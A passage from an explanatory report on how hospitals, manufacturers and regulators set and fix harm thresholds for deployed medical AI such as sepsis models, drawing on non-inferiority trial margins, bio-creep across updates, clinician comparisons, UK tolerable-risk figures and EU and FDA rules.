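Drug regulators reason similarly about non-inferiority trials, which compare a new drug with an established one when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The trial has to rule out statistically that the new drug is worse by more than a set margin. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), agreed by regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, caps that margin at the smallest effect the established drug would reliably have over placebo. A larger margin could let through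 a drug that does nothing. In guidance from 2016, the FDA calls the established drug's whole effect, estimated from past trials, M1. It usually expects a smaller margin, M2, set by clinical judgement as the largest acceptable loss of that effect.

For a deployed AI system, the approved version takes the place of the established drug and the fallback takes the place of the placebo. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model had a net benefit of 0.058 before drift, and doctors without it had 0.047, so M1 is 0.011. Drift lowered the model's net benefit by 0.009, which is just within M1. If the hospital had wanted to keep at least half of the model's advantage, M2 would have been about 0.0055 and the model would have failed.

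M1 also has to allow for uncertainty. In an example from the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the confidence interval for the established drug's advantage runs from 10 to 16 points. The largest possible margin is then 10, the lower end of that interval, and a margin of 4 preserves at least 60 per cent of the advantage. If the hospital's estimate of 0.011 had an interval from 0.003 to 0.019, M1 would shrink to 0.003 and the drifted model would fail.

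The European Medicines Agency does not accept preserving a fraction of an advantage, such as 60 per cent, as a sufficient clinical justification for a limit. If a drug is very effective, losing even a modest fraction of its effect may be unacceptable. The agency also rejects margins that researchers choose only because a trial of practical size could test them. A small hospital whose data can reveal only a rise of at least 2 percentage points in severe errors will be similarly tempted to set its margin at 2 points, but it should admit that it cannot check the stricter limit its patients need.

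The weakest premise is that the fallback stays as good as it was at approval. Drug regulators call the equivalent premise the constancy assumption. It can fail over time because doctors get less practice at recognising sepsis unaided, or because a new blood test makes them better at it. The European Medicines Agency asks for a stricter margin when planners expect such changes, which helps if the changes are small. A hospital could also measure the fallback's performance again, for example using patients treated while the system was offline.

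Careless measurement makes this kind of limit easier to meet. If the severe-error rate rises from 1.0 to 2.0 per cent but reviewers recognise only half of the errors, they will record a rise from 0.5 to 1.0 per cent, which will appear to be within a margin of 0.5 points. ICH warns of the same problem in drug trials, where poor compliance or badly applied diagnostic criteria can make an ineffective drug look non-inferior.

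Performance at approval may also be a poor standard, because a system that was far better than its fallback could get much worse and still help patients. However, the hospital agreed to use the system on the evidence available at approval. If performance has since fallen well below that level, that evidence is out of date and someone has to review the decision, though the drop alone does not show that the system should be switched off.

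### The ratchet

A new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even if it is measurably worse than the old one. In one of the FDA's examples, the confidence interval for the loss of effectiveness lies entirely above zero but below M1. One such loss may be tolerable, but developers can update software many times, and the losses add up. The table shows a system with a margin of 0.5 points.

| Version | Severe-error rate | Rise since the last version | Rise since approval |
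|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 1.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 3 | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

If the hospital judges each update against the version before it, all three pass, and severe errors rise from 100 to 250 per 10,000 patients. Only the first update passes if the hospital judges each one against the approved version. These figures are the limiting case, because a statistical test would reliably pass only rises somewhat smaller than the margin.

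Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software with a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one declined. An approval rule that compared each update with the last approved version let through about nine updates on average. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 in the original version to 0.715, a total loss larger than the 5-point margin.

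Comparing every update with the original version kept sensitivity at 0.779, but a fixed reference protects only the original level of performance. In another simulation, the original version had a sensitivity of 0.697, and the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Sensitivity reached 0.801 under the rule that compared each update with the last approved version, but ended at 0.749 with the fixed reference, which allowed later versions to lose half of the improvement.

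Feng and colleagues propose approving an update only if, compared with every version approved so far, it is within the margin on all measures and better on at least one. Their rule also caps the expected number of bad approvals over a set period, because any test will sometimes pass a bad update, and more tests mean more mistakes. The rule prevented bio-creep in the first simulation and kept the gains in the second, where final sensitivity was 0.799. However, it slows improvement. When every proposed update was much better than the current version, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the run, versus 0.771 under the rule that compared updates only with the last version.

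The remedy assumes that patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the versions change over time, average sensitivity under their rule was 0.687, compared with 0.712 for a hospital that never updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval methods that still work when the data change.

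When patients change, it also matters whether the fixed reference is a number or a version of the software. Suppose patients become sicker, and the approved version would now have a severe-error rate of 1.8 per cent, compared with 1.6 for a proposed update. Under a fixed limit of 1.5 per cent, the hospital would reject the update and keep the worse version. Running the approved version in the background on current patients would show that the update is better. But the same comparison would also favour an update with a rate of 4.6 per cent if the approved version had deteriorated to 4.8. The comparison helps the hospital choose between versions, but the hospital still needs a fixed number or the fallback to decide whether to use either of them.

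A ratchet can also develop when nobody changes the software. Suppose the rate of severe errors starts at 1.0 per cent and rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, reaching 3.0 per cent after five years. If staff compare each year only with the one before, a margin of 0.5 points never triggers a review.

### No worse than clinicians

Another argument sets the limit at clinicians' rate of severe errors. If clinicians would otherwise have treated the patients, and the system makes severe errors no more often than clinicians do, then using it exposes patients to no extra harm.

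Clinicians' error rates differ, though, so the hospital has to choose which clinicians to compare with. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, ask whether the standard should be the average or the best human. Suppose doctors in one hospital have severe-error rates from 0.5 to 2.0 per cent, with an average of 1.2, and the system has a rate of 1.0, which is better than the average doctor's but worse than the best doctor's. The relevant comparison is with the doctor the patient would otherwise have seen. Replacing junior doctors at night, whose rate is 2.0 per cent, would mean 10 fewer severe errors per 1,000 patients, while replacing the best specialist would mean 5 more.

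The threshold also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients for skin cancer every year, while everybody else depends on a general practitioner noticing a suspicious mole. A system that replaces the dermatologists would have to outperform them. One that only supports the general practitioners, or one that prioritizes patients for the dermatologists, could be useful at a lower level of performance.

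They also note an argument for holding AI to a higher standard than people, since its decisions may be harder to contest and may be biased. But a higher standard can harm patients. If doctors have a severe-error rate of 1.2 per cent and a hospital refuses a system with a rate of 1.0 per cent until it reaches 0.6, patients suffer 2 extra severe errors per 1,000 cases while they wait. If the concern is that nobody can challenge a decision, a right to a second opinion addresses it more directly than a stricter error limit.

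Most systems advise clinicians rather than replace them, so the hospital also has to measure how well doctors perform when using the system. In the example with 100 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients, doctors alone found 60 and the model found 80. If their misses were independent and staff treated everyone whom either flagged, they would miss 8 cases, though they would treat more patients needlessly. With the same model accuracy, they would miss at least 20 if doctors stopped looking for sepsis in patients the model did not flag.

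Long use of the system can also weaken the comparison with clinicians. If doctors lose their unaided skill and the hospital keeps measuring the system against unaided doctors, the limit loosens every year, which is the same ratchet effect described earlier.

Basing a CVaR limit on clinicians' performance requires measuring their worst losses as well as their average loss. Reviewers would have to look equally carefully for errors by clinicians and by the system, in similar patients, and score them on the same loss scale. This is difficult because the system leaves a record of every output, while a doctor who never considered sepsis may leave nothing about it in the notes. The comparison also needs many patients. If clinicians and the system both have a true severe-error rate of 1 per cent, a trial needs about 6,200 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the system's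 rate is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher.

The best doctor is even harder to identify. If ten equally good doctors each treat 500 patients and have a true severe-error rate of 1 per cent, each will make 5 severe errors on average. By luck, the one with the best record will typically have made only about 2, a rate of 0.4 per cent. A limit based on that record would require a lower error rate than any of them truly has.

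The clinicians' error rate is better suited to deciding when to withdraw a system than to setting a target for it. When a hospital switches a system off, its patients go back to those clinicians, so their error rate is the right comparison for that decision. But errors are not acceptable just because they are usual. If 1 patient in 100 comes to severe harm under ordinary care, the hospital should try to improve on that rate.

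### Risks that society already tolerates

Safety regulators in other industries have published numerical limits on the risk of death. The argument for applying one of these limits to medical AI is that if society tolerates a certain risk from a chemical plant, it has no reason to object to the same risk from a sepsis model.

The best-known figures come from the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region of risk, a broadly acceptable one and one in between. Risks in the middle region are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth. The consultancy Risktec gives the thresholds that hazardous industries generally use for the yearly risk to one person. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers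 and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable for both.

Risktec explains that HSE first used 1 in 1,000 as a limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. This method assumes that existing risks show what people will accept. The American engineer Chauncey Starr defended that assumption in 1969. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as flying, driving and hunting, and treated the pattern as evidence of society's "revealed preferences". He concluded that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them.

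Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected that people often face a risk because they don't know about it or have no affordable alternative. In a survey they published in 1978, 76 people in Oregon were asked about 30 activities and technologies and thought many of the existing risks were too high. That would be hard to explain if people had freely accepted those risks at their current levels. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the objection doesn't depend on the survey. A death rate measures the risk people have faced, which may be higher than the risk they would have agreed to.

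Defenders of HSE's figures can reply that HSE consulted the public on the framework as well as relying on behaviour. The preface to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports more than 150 responses and no area in which the proposed criteria would cause difficulty. However, the use of the figures is disputed even in industry. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise how companies apply them in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

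The figures are poorly suited to patients in any case. Somebody who lives near a chemical plant may get little from it and would be safer if it closed, whereas a patient with suspected sepsis is already in danger and may be worse off without the system. System A's death rate in the earlier comparison was 40 times the public limit of 1 in 10,000, yet switching it off could have led to more deaths. Fischhoff and others later argued that no level of risk is acceptable in isolation, because people choose between options that each have their own risks and benefits.

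HSE's three regions are easier to apply to medical AI than its numbers. A hospital could treat a system as unacceptable when it is worse than the fallback, leave it alone when the remaining harm is trivial, and keep reducing the harm in between as long as the effort is worthwhile. These boundaries resemble the withdrawal and repair levels derived from net benefit.

Medical device law relies on ISO 14971, a risk management standard. The standard requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. It does not specify what level of risk is acceptable, so a manufacturer that cites ISO 14971 as the reason for a limit of 1 in 10,000 has shown that it followed a process but must still explain why it chose that number.

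### One in 10,000 of what?

A risk of 1 in 10,000 means little without a unit of exposure. If a hospital has 12,000 five-day stays a year, each by a different patient, and a sepsis model scores every patient every 15 minutes, each stay produces 480 scores.

| Severe harm limited to 1 in 10,000 per | Harms allowed in this hospital |
|---|---|
| Score | 576 a year |
| Stay | 1.2 a year |
| Year of patient time under the model | 1 in about 61 years |
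| Hospital using the system, each year | 1 in 10,000 years |

A document could describe any of the four rows as "a risk of 1 in 10,000". The first allows severe harm in almost 5 per cent of stays if each harm affects a different patient. The last allows one harm about every 14 years across the 731 hospitals that Epic counted as users of its sepsis model. If this last limit applied to the software as a whole instead of to each hospital, it would allow one harm every 10,000 years across all 731.

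HSE's figures apply to one person over a year. For patients who have only one stay a year, that is the same as the second row, but a limit per stay would allow a patient with ten stays ten times the yearly risk. The Open University notes that risks can also refer to a hypothetical lifetime of 70 years, and that a published risk of one in a million is often an upper bound, so the true risk may be much lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 7 in 1,000 over 70 years. A hospital that compares its best estimate with a limit meant for upper bounds will be less cautious than the people who wrote the limit.

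### Conventional levels

A hospital could also adopt a conventional figure, such as a tail level of 0.95 or 0.99. Everyone who reports CVaR at 0.95 can compare results if they also use the same loss scale and count patients the same way. A convention also makes it harder for a manufacturer to try different tail levels until one makes its product look safe. Banks use conventional percentiles for similar reasons.

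The objection that 0.95 is arbitrary is weak, because the rule is meant for coordination and the exact tail level hardly matters as long as everyone uses the same one. But the tail level determines only which patients to average over. How much harm to allow among them is a separate choice, and agreement can't show that it is right. Every hospital could adopt a CVaR limit of 10 and that limit could still be wrong.

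The familiar figure of 95 per cent can also mean different things. A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95 per cent of the time. A tail level of 0.95 places 95 per cent of patients outside the tail. A system with 95 per cent sensitivity misses 1 case in 20. The use of 95 per cent as the usual standard of evidence in drug trials is therefore no reason to choose 0.95 as a tail level.

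A very high accuracy threshold may be no safer than a lower one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app that claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy. If 2 people in 1,000 have melanoma, a model that clears everybody is also 99.8 per cent accurate but misses every cancer.

A convention is most useful as a default. A hospital could report CVaR at both 0.95 and 0.99 and give a clinical reason for its limit at each level. Reporting both would have shown the difference between systems A and B. Drug regulators have been cautious about treating a convention as more than a default. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin*, which the 2025 draft would replace, states that no rule for the margin can cover all clinical situations.

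### Who should choose

These arguments produce very different limits for the same system. With the rates in the examples, the limit on severe errors is 1.5 per cent if it is based on performance at approval plus a margin, 1.2 per cent if based on the average doctor, 0.5 per cent if based on the best doctor, and 0.01 per cent if based on a tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000 per stay. A system with a severe-error rate of 1.0 per cent meets the first two limits and fails the other two, so whoever chooses the argument largely decides whether the system passes.

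Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues regard this as unavoidable. They describe the acceptance threshold as a choice about how much harm to tolerate, which depends on earlier choices of measures, weights and test data. They expect European technical standards to cover procedure and leave the hard value judgements to the companies that build AI systems, with regulators checking them afterwards. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds a similar gap for harms such as bias and loss of privacy, for which the law sets no numerical limits.

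Manufacturers know most about how their systems fail, but they lose sales when a system is withdrawn. Feng and colleagues point out that makers of medical products have sometimes changed them for financial gain, such as by replacing a product so often that competitors couldn't make a fair comparison. Hospitals know their patients and what care they can provide without the system, but most see too few severe errors to judge a limit from their own records. A regulator can combine evidence from many hospitals and stop companies from competing by setting lax limits, but it cannot know how good each hospital's night staff are.

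Patients have the strongest claim to say how bad a harm is because they bear it. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives on what loss of effect is clinically relevant, especially when evidence is sparse. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* advises officials to take explicit steps to involve the public alongside the technical analysis. A panel of patients would struggle to choose between a CVaR of 10 and one of 12, so analysts can instead ask whether one death is worse than ten long stays in intensive care and work out what the answer implies for the limit.

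It makes sense to divide the work of choosing a threshold. Patients and clinicians would judge the harms, and the regulator would set the units and an outer limit. The manufacturer would publish the evidence on performance but would not have the final say on how much harm its product may cause. Each hospital would then decide at what level to withdraw the system, based on what it would use instead. That level could be stricter than the regulator's limit but not laxer.

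### One limit for groups with unequal risk

A system can meet a limit overall while exceeding it in one group. Suppose its severe-error rate is 0.8 per cent among 9,000 patients and 2.8 per cent among another 1,000 from a minority. The overall rate is 1.0 per cent, which meets a limit of 1.5 per cent, but the minority's rate is almost twice that limit. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to meet the threshold in every relevant subgroup. They also warn that checking one characteristic at a time, such as sex or ethnicity, can miss poor performance among patients with a particular combination of characteristics.

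Applying the same limit to every group may not protect the group at greatest risk, although it treats patients equally in one sense. A single limit of 1.5 per cent would require switching the system off for the minority whether their severe-error rate under ordinary care is 4.0 or 2.0 per cent. If the rate is 4.0 per cent, switching the system off would raise the number of severe errors in that group from 28 to 40. If it is 2.0 per cent, the system causes 8 extra severe errors in that group, even if it helps everyone else.

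The public may also care how a risk is distributed, not only how large it is. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that society may want to control risks that offend its sense of equity and fairness. HSE allows workers ten times the yearly risk it allows the public, which one could defend on the grounds that workers are paid and have some choice. Patients from a minority get no comparable compensation for being harder for a model to assess.

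A hospital could compare each group with that group's own fallback when deciding whether to withdraw the system. This would give a looser limit to a group that has always received poor care, so the hospital can apply the same limit to every group when deciding whether to investigate and repair. If the minority's fallback rate is 4.0 per cent, the hospital would keep the system running for them while it found out why they suffer severe errors more than three times as often as other patients.

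## Fixing the threshold in advance, in principle and in law

A hospital that has chosen a limit can still change it after the system crosses it, and the people involved have reasons to do so. Nurses and doctors have built their routines around the system, the managers who bought it would have to explain the purchase, and the manufacturer could lose a customer. Excuses are also easy to find. In any month, a hospital may have admitted older patients, switched laboratory tests, adopted a new coding rule, lost some data or had bad luck. If each of these five explanations independently had a one in five chance of seeming to fit when it was not the real cause, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one seemed to fit.

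The argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that people who already know the result can choose a limit that accommodates it. Drug trials have stopping boundaries for a similar reason. Before a trial begins, the investigators write down how strong the interim evidence must be for them to stop early, because otherwise they could keep looking until the results suited them. If they test the data at five evenly spaced points, each at the usual 5 per cent level, a drug that does nothing has about a 14 per cent chance of seeming to have an effect at least once. The committee monitoring a trial can still continue past a boundary, but its members know that they have passed it and have to give a reason.

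The comparison with trials is imperfect because a trial admits only patients who meet written criteria and usually ends within a few years. Its boundary therefore applies to the kind of patient the investigators had in mind, whereas a sepsis model may run for a decade on any patient who arrives at the hospital.

### When commitment helps

Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly and cared only about patients would gain nothing by fixing a threshold in advance, because they could decide at least as well after seeing the data. The case for fixing one therefore depends on how badly the people in charge are likely to judge the evidence when a system crosses the threshold, and on whether outsiders can check them.

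A rough example illustrates how poor that judgement must be for a commitment to review every crossing to be better. Suppose a system crosses its limit ten times, four of them because of real faults. Staff who are free to decide each time dismiss two of the four faults and five of the six harmless crossings. They hold three reviews instead of ten, and two faults stay in place. The commitment is better if overlooking one fault is worse than holding three and a half extra reviews, which is likely if the fault goes on harming patients. But staff who could reliably tell faults from false alarms would avoid six reviews without missing a fault, so the commitment would only give them unnecessary work.

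### A limit raised the week after a crossing

Suppose a hospital limits severe errors by an AI system to 1.5 per cent of patients, and in March the rate reaches 1.75 per cent. A week later the hospital raises the limit to 2 per cent. It explains that a nearby unit for older people has closed, so a larger share of its own patients are now frail, and the system has always made more severe errors with frail patients. The explanation may be true, but the overall rate could also have reached 1.75 per cent because the system had become less accurate with the same mix of patients.

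| | At approval | Patients changed | System got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are frail | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Severe-error rate, frail patients | 3.0% | 3.0% | 4.75% |
| Severe-error rate, other patients | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Overall rate | 1.0% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Overall rate if 20% were frail | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.75% |

If only the patients have changed, each patient faces the same risk as before, and a review could reasonably clear the system. If the system has got worse, the risk has doubled for most patients, and a hospital that treats 12,000 patients a year will have 90 additional severe errors. Both situations fall within a limit of 2 per cent. The hospital could have distinguished them by calculating the last row, without changing the limit.

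Even if the explanation is right, the hospital picked 2 per cent knowing that the limit had to be above 1.75 per cent. The new limit may also remain after the reason for it has gone. If the unit for older people reopens and the share of frail patients falls back to 20 per cent, an unchanged system will return to a rate of 1.0 per cent. Every patient's risk could then double before the system reached the limit, and nobody would have much reason to lower the limit again.

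The hospital also had little need to raise the limit. If crossing the limit leads to a review rather than an automatic shutdown, the hospital could have kept the limit, held the review and recorded in it that its patients had changed.

### Objections to a fixed limit

People know least about a system before they start using it, and a limit copied from another hospital may fit no better than a copied alert score. A hospital could instead fix a formula in advance, such as the severe-error rate among its first 3,000 patients plus half a percentage point. The resulting limit would be imprecise. If the true rate is 1.0 per cent, the measured rate could by chance fall anywhere from about 0.65 to 1.35 per cent, so the limit could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.85 per cent. A system that started badly would also get a looser limit. The formula therefore needs a cap, and the severe-error rate of the fallback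 is an obvious one.

A more serious objection is that staff and manufacturers will try to improve the measured result instead of safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, makes a similar argument in its comments to the FDA on generative AI, warning that sharp lines between risk categories would lead manufacturers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber has an interest in looser rules, and it was writing about device categories, but a performance limit creates the same incentive. If the limit is 15 severe errors in 1,000 patients, a team with 16 can meet it by persuading a reviewer to grade two of them as moderate, while the limit gives a team with 11 no reason to get down to 6.

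This can hurt patients even if nobody cheats. At approval, the hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them frail, and the system causes 10 severe errors, 6 of them in frail patients. To stay well below the limit, the hospital stops using the system for half of the frail patients, which seems sensible because it performs worst for them. The severe-error rate among the 900 patients still under the system falls from 1 per cent to 0.78 per cent. But if frail patients have a severe-error rate of 4 per cent under ordinary care, the 100 who lost the system now suffer 4 severe errors instead of 3. The total rises from 10 to 11, even though the monitored rate has fallen.

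Fixing the limit in advance gives people somewhat more reason to manipulate the data, because they can no longer move the limit. The hospital therefore has to fix its measurement method as firmly as the limit. It can count every eligible patient whether or not the system scored them, have harm graded by reviewers who do not know how close the total is to the limit, and pair measures that are hard to satisfy together, such as calibration and AUC. It should also report the rate itself, so that a slow rise from 0.8 to 1.4 per cent is visible even if the rate never crosses the 1.5 per cent limit.

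### Rules for changing the limit

None of these objections requires a limit that never changes. A hospital can also fix in advance how it will revise the limit:

- A panel makes the decision, and nobody on it sells, bought or manages the system.
- The panel needs evidence of a kind named beforehand, such as a change in the mix of patients, and cannot rely on the crossing alone.
- The panel makes no change while a review is open, and a new limit applies only to later patients.
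- The panel meets on a fixed schedule and considers lowering the limit as well as raising it.

Under these rules, the hospital in the example would have kept its 1.5 per cent limit in March and opened a review. If the review found that only the patients had changed, the panel could afterwards apply the same limit to the rate recalculated for a fixed share of frail patients, shown in the last row of the table. That rate would still cross the limit if the system's performance declined, but not because a neighbouring unit had closed.

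That adjustment depends on a stable definition of "frail". Suppose that 100 of the 800 other patients are borderline cases, and that 2 severe errors occurred among them. If staff start recording these patients as frail, the error rate falls in both groups, from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent among the frail and from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent among the rest. The recalculated overall rate drops from 1.0 to 0.76 per cent, although no patient's outcome has changed. The panel would therefore need to fix the definition along with the limit.

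Someone can also rewrite the rules for revising a threshold. A hospital can make that harder by giving an outside body, usually a regulator, the final decision on such changes.

### What European law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), already covers AI sold as a medical device. Annex III requires the manufacturer's post-market surveillance plan to contain "suitable indicators and threshold values" for continually reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The annex specifies neither, so the manufacturer must choose both, and the indicator could be calibration error, CVaR or a count of complaints. The annex also has no rule on who may change a threshold or when.

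The annex is more specific about trend reporting, which Article 88 covers. The plan must state how the manufacturer will establish a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents, and over what observation period. The manufacturer still chooses the method. Statistical significance is a strange substitute for a safety limit, because the rise needed to reach it depends on how many incidents the manufacturer expects. At a one-sided 5 per cent level, a manufacturer that expects 10 incidents would need to see 16, a rise of 60 per cent, while one that expects 1,000 would need only about 1,053. A device with a high but steady number of incidents would never show an increase.

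These duties fall on the manufacturer, whose figures may combine data from many hospitals. If 99 hospitals have a severe-error rate of 1.0 per cent and one more of the same size rises to 4.0 per cent, the combined rate is only 1.03 per cent. A hospital that relied on the manufacturer's threshold might never learn that its own rate was higher.

Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the AI Act text in force since July 2026, also requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. This puts the commitment argument into law, at least for testing. The article sets no number and does not define a probabilistic threshold. The phrase could mean a limit on a probability, such as a severe-error rate of 1.5 per cent, or a required degree of confidence that the rate is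 below the limit. Under a 1.5 per cent limit, a system that causes 10 severe errors in 1,000 test patients passes on the first reading, because its observed rate is 1.0 per cent, but fails on the second if the provider must be 95 per cent confident, because the upper confidence bound is about 1.7 per cent.

Article 9 requires providers to review and update their risk management regularly and to evaluate new risks using data from the Article 72 monitoring system, but it does not require a system in use to keep meeting its test threshold. Providers must also reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable", though the article does not specify who decides this. A manufacturer may combine these steps with the risk procedures it already follows under device law, so one document could hold both sets of thresholds.

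The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments now in force, delays them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that this is a year later than the previous date. The duties will cover most medical AI, because a device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. They may not cover some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves.

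Two developments could still narrow the duties. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act where device law has equivalent requirements, and nobody yet knows whether it will treat the threshold values in Annex III as equivalent to the thresholds in Article 9. The Commission also proposed a revision of device law in December 2025 that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Taylor Wessing still described that revision as forthcoming in its analysis of the May 2026 political agreement. The device industry lobbied for a similar result in the Omnibus, and the European Parliament supported it, but the final compromise left it out.

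### Acceptance criteria in the United States

The nearest US equivalent to a binding threshold applies to software updates. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for any significant change to a device. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer's original application describes future updates and the tests they must pass. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) calls the pass marks "pre-defined acceptance criteria". If an update meets them, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. If not, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. FDA issued a new version of the guidance in August 2025, under which a change that cannot meet the criteria still needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr (2025).

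The guidance calls for a number but doesn't give one. In one of its examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable, so that it raises fewer false alarms. The update has to lower the false alarm rate significantly while keeping sensitivity within a margin of "z%" of the original device's "y%". According to a footnote, a real plan should include specific values whenever possible.

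Even with values filled in, whether an update meets the criterion also depends on the amount of test data. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90 per cent, the margin is 2 points and the updated version detects 89.5 per cent of unstable patients. If the manufacturer tests it on 1,000 such patients, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is 87.6 per cent, which is below 88, so the update fails. With 5,000 patients and the same measured sensitivity, the lower end is 88.6 per cent and the update passes.

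All the examples in the guidance are hypothetical. The FDA recommends that public summaries of real plans include the performance requirements, but it lets manufacturers leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Outsiders may therefore not be able to learn what number a manufacturer committed to, let alone why.

The plan commits manufacturers to a limit much more firmly than anything in the European texts. A manufacturer that wants to change an authorised plan generally has to apply to the FDA again, and the agency recommends sending a version with the changes marked. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. An authorised plan is therefore binding, although the FDA's guidance is not. The guidance also helps guard against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated, because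 it recommends that manufacturers compare each update with both the original device and the latest version.

The manufacturer may repeat a failed test if an analysis of the cause finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. That is reasonable if, for example, a hospital sent corrupted files, but it also leaves some room to explain away a real failure. An update that should fail, but has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test on fresh data, has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. A manufacturer could close this gap by stating in advance how many repeats it will allow.

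The larger limitation is that acceptance criteria apply only to proposed updates, not to the version already in use. A manufacturer that never updates its device never has to test it against them, however far its performance drifts. The guidance does expect manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates. It includes questions about whether they have criteria for going back to an earlier version and how they would respond to an unexpected decline, but it does not prescribe the answers.

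### What the FDA has asked about deployed systems

The FDA has so far approached limits for deployed systems by asking questions. On 30 September 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*), it invited the public to describe how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Two of the questions in FDA's *Request For Public Comment* directly concern thresholds. The agency asked what triggers a more intensive evaluation, and how people define a decline in performance and respond to it. It was most interested in methods already in use at scale. The document sets no number, method or duty, and the questions suggest that the agency had no settled answer.

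FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that produce text or other open-ended output, is no more binding. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), it proposes to grade these devices by how directly they lead to action, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank fairly high on the first scale and very high on the second. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper does not set a level of scrutiny for each combination.

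The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. For monitoring, Lenz lists repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of a sample of outputs and tracking of declining performance. None of these methods sets a limit on acceptable performance, and such limits would matter more under this arrangement. Suppose a device reaches the market after making 5 severe errors in a test on 500 patients. The measured rate is 1.0 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.1 per cent. If it is 2.0 per cent, a hospital with 1,000 patients a month will have 10 more severe errors a month than expected from the measured rate. Monitoring makes up for the weaker evidence only if someone has decided beforehand what rate would be too high.

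Lenz objects that acceptance criteria should follow from a written statement of what the device has to do, and that the paper does not explain how to write one for a device whose output varies from one use to the next. She also doubts that the agency will make the trade, because it has suggested similar ones before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through. Some of the monitoring ideas might need new legal powers, but the FDA already has one way to require monitoring for a new type of device. Its slides on generative AI list a performance monitoring plan as a possible special control, which is a condition the agency attaches to a device type.

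RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the respondents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two scales to guide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them to decide automatically how the FDA regulates it. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples, and for requirements that rise gradually with risk. These two requests are in tension because an objective criterion usually includes a cutoff, where requirements jump. Separate levels for warning and action, as Rotalinti and colleagues recommend for drift, would at least make each jump smaller.

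The Chamber also wants the FDA to count harm from sending people to hospital needlessly as well as from failing to send them. If the loss included only missed emergencies, a chatbot could meet even the strictest CVaR limit by telling everyone to go to hospital.

The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency took more than five years to get from its first discussion paper on updates to AI devices, in April 2019, to its final guidance on change control plans, in December 2024. At that pace, guidance on generative devices would arrive in the spring of 2032.

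## Deciding from limited data that a threshold has been crossed

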